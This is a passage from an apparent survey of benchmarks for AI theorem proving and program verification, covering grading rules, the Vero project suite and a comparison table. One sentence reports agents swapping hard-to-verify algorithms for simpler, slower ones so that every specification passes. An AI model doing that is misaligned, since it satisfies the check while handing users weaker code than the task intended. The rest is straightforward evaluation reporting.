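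The lowest scores in the table partly measure whether a model finishes within the turn limit. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted, but it usually ran out of turns before submitting. Grading rules also affect scores slightly. Vals AI used to reject proofs that rely on the result of a compiled program but now accepts them, which changed the scores of seven models by one problem each. Zhu and colleagues still reject such proofs.

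Keeping the set private protects the Lean statements and proofs, but many of the exercises have published solutions in ordinary language. Privacy also prevents outsiders from auditing the statements, though the systems with perfect scores have at least shown that all 100 can be proved.

### Which suite to use

The strongest models solve nearly all the tasks in several of these suites, but their scores still differ on tasks that involve a whole project. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) translates 43 real code projects into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent had 90 minutes per project and passed only if it proved every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort completed two each.

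The score depends heavily on whether one counts specifications or projects. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. In its unfinished projects, the unproved specifications often depended on the same missing invariants. The pass rule also doesn't reward efficient code. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one and proved everything. Newer models would probably do better, and the slower agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out.

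In the table below, "separates strong models" refers to the latest scores covered here, some of which predate the current models.

| Question | Closest suite | Separates strong models? | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model finish a Dafny proof? | DafnyBench | Barely. The best scores are around 90% or higher | Writing the program or specification; projects with several files |
| Can it prove a lemma in a Coq project? | CoqStoq | Mainly on long proofs. Agents prove about 90% of a random sample | Deciding which lemmas to state; repairing proofs after code changes |
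| Can it prove a lemma in a Lean project? | VeriSoftBench | Yes, but the best score of 41% is from older models | The same, and earlier lemmas from the file |
| Can it verify part of a Rust system? | VeruSAGE-Bench, without helper lemmas | Yes. The two models tested scored 57% and 87% | Designing the system and its specification |
| Can it prove a hard competition theorem? | PutnamBench | No. Several systems have solved all 672, so only cost differs | Programs; unfamiliar definitions |
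| Can it build mathematics that Mathlib lacks? | AutoformBench | Yes. Scores range from 44% to 82% | Whether anyone else could reuse the code |
| Can it translate a theorem faithfully? | ProofNet# | Unclear, for lack of recent scores | Research mathematics; correct translations that the test can't recognize |
| Can it write a faithful specification? | CLEVER, with its faulty references corrected | Unclear. The faulty references distort the current scores | Large programs; requirements that nobody wrote down |
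| Can it write one verified algorithm? | AlgoVeri | Yes. The best scores were 56% in Dafny and 26% in Verus and Lean | Writing the specification; programs with many parts |
| Can it build a whole verified program? | Vero | Yes. Agents completed between 2 and 27 of 43 projects | Writing the specifications; concurrent programs; later changes to the code |
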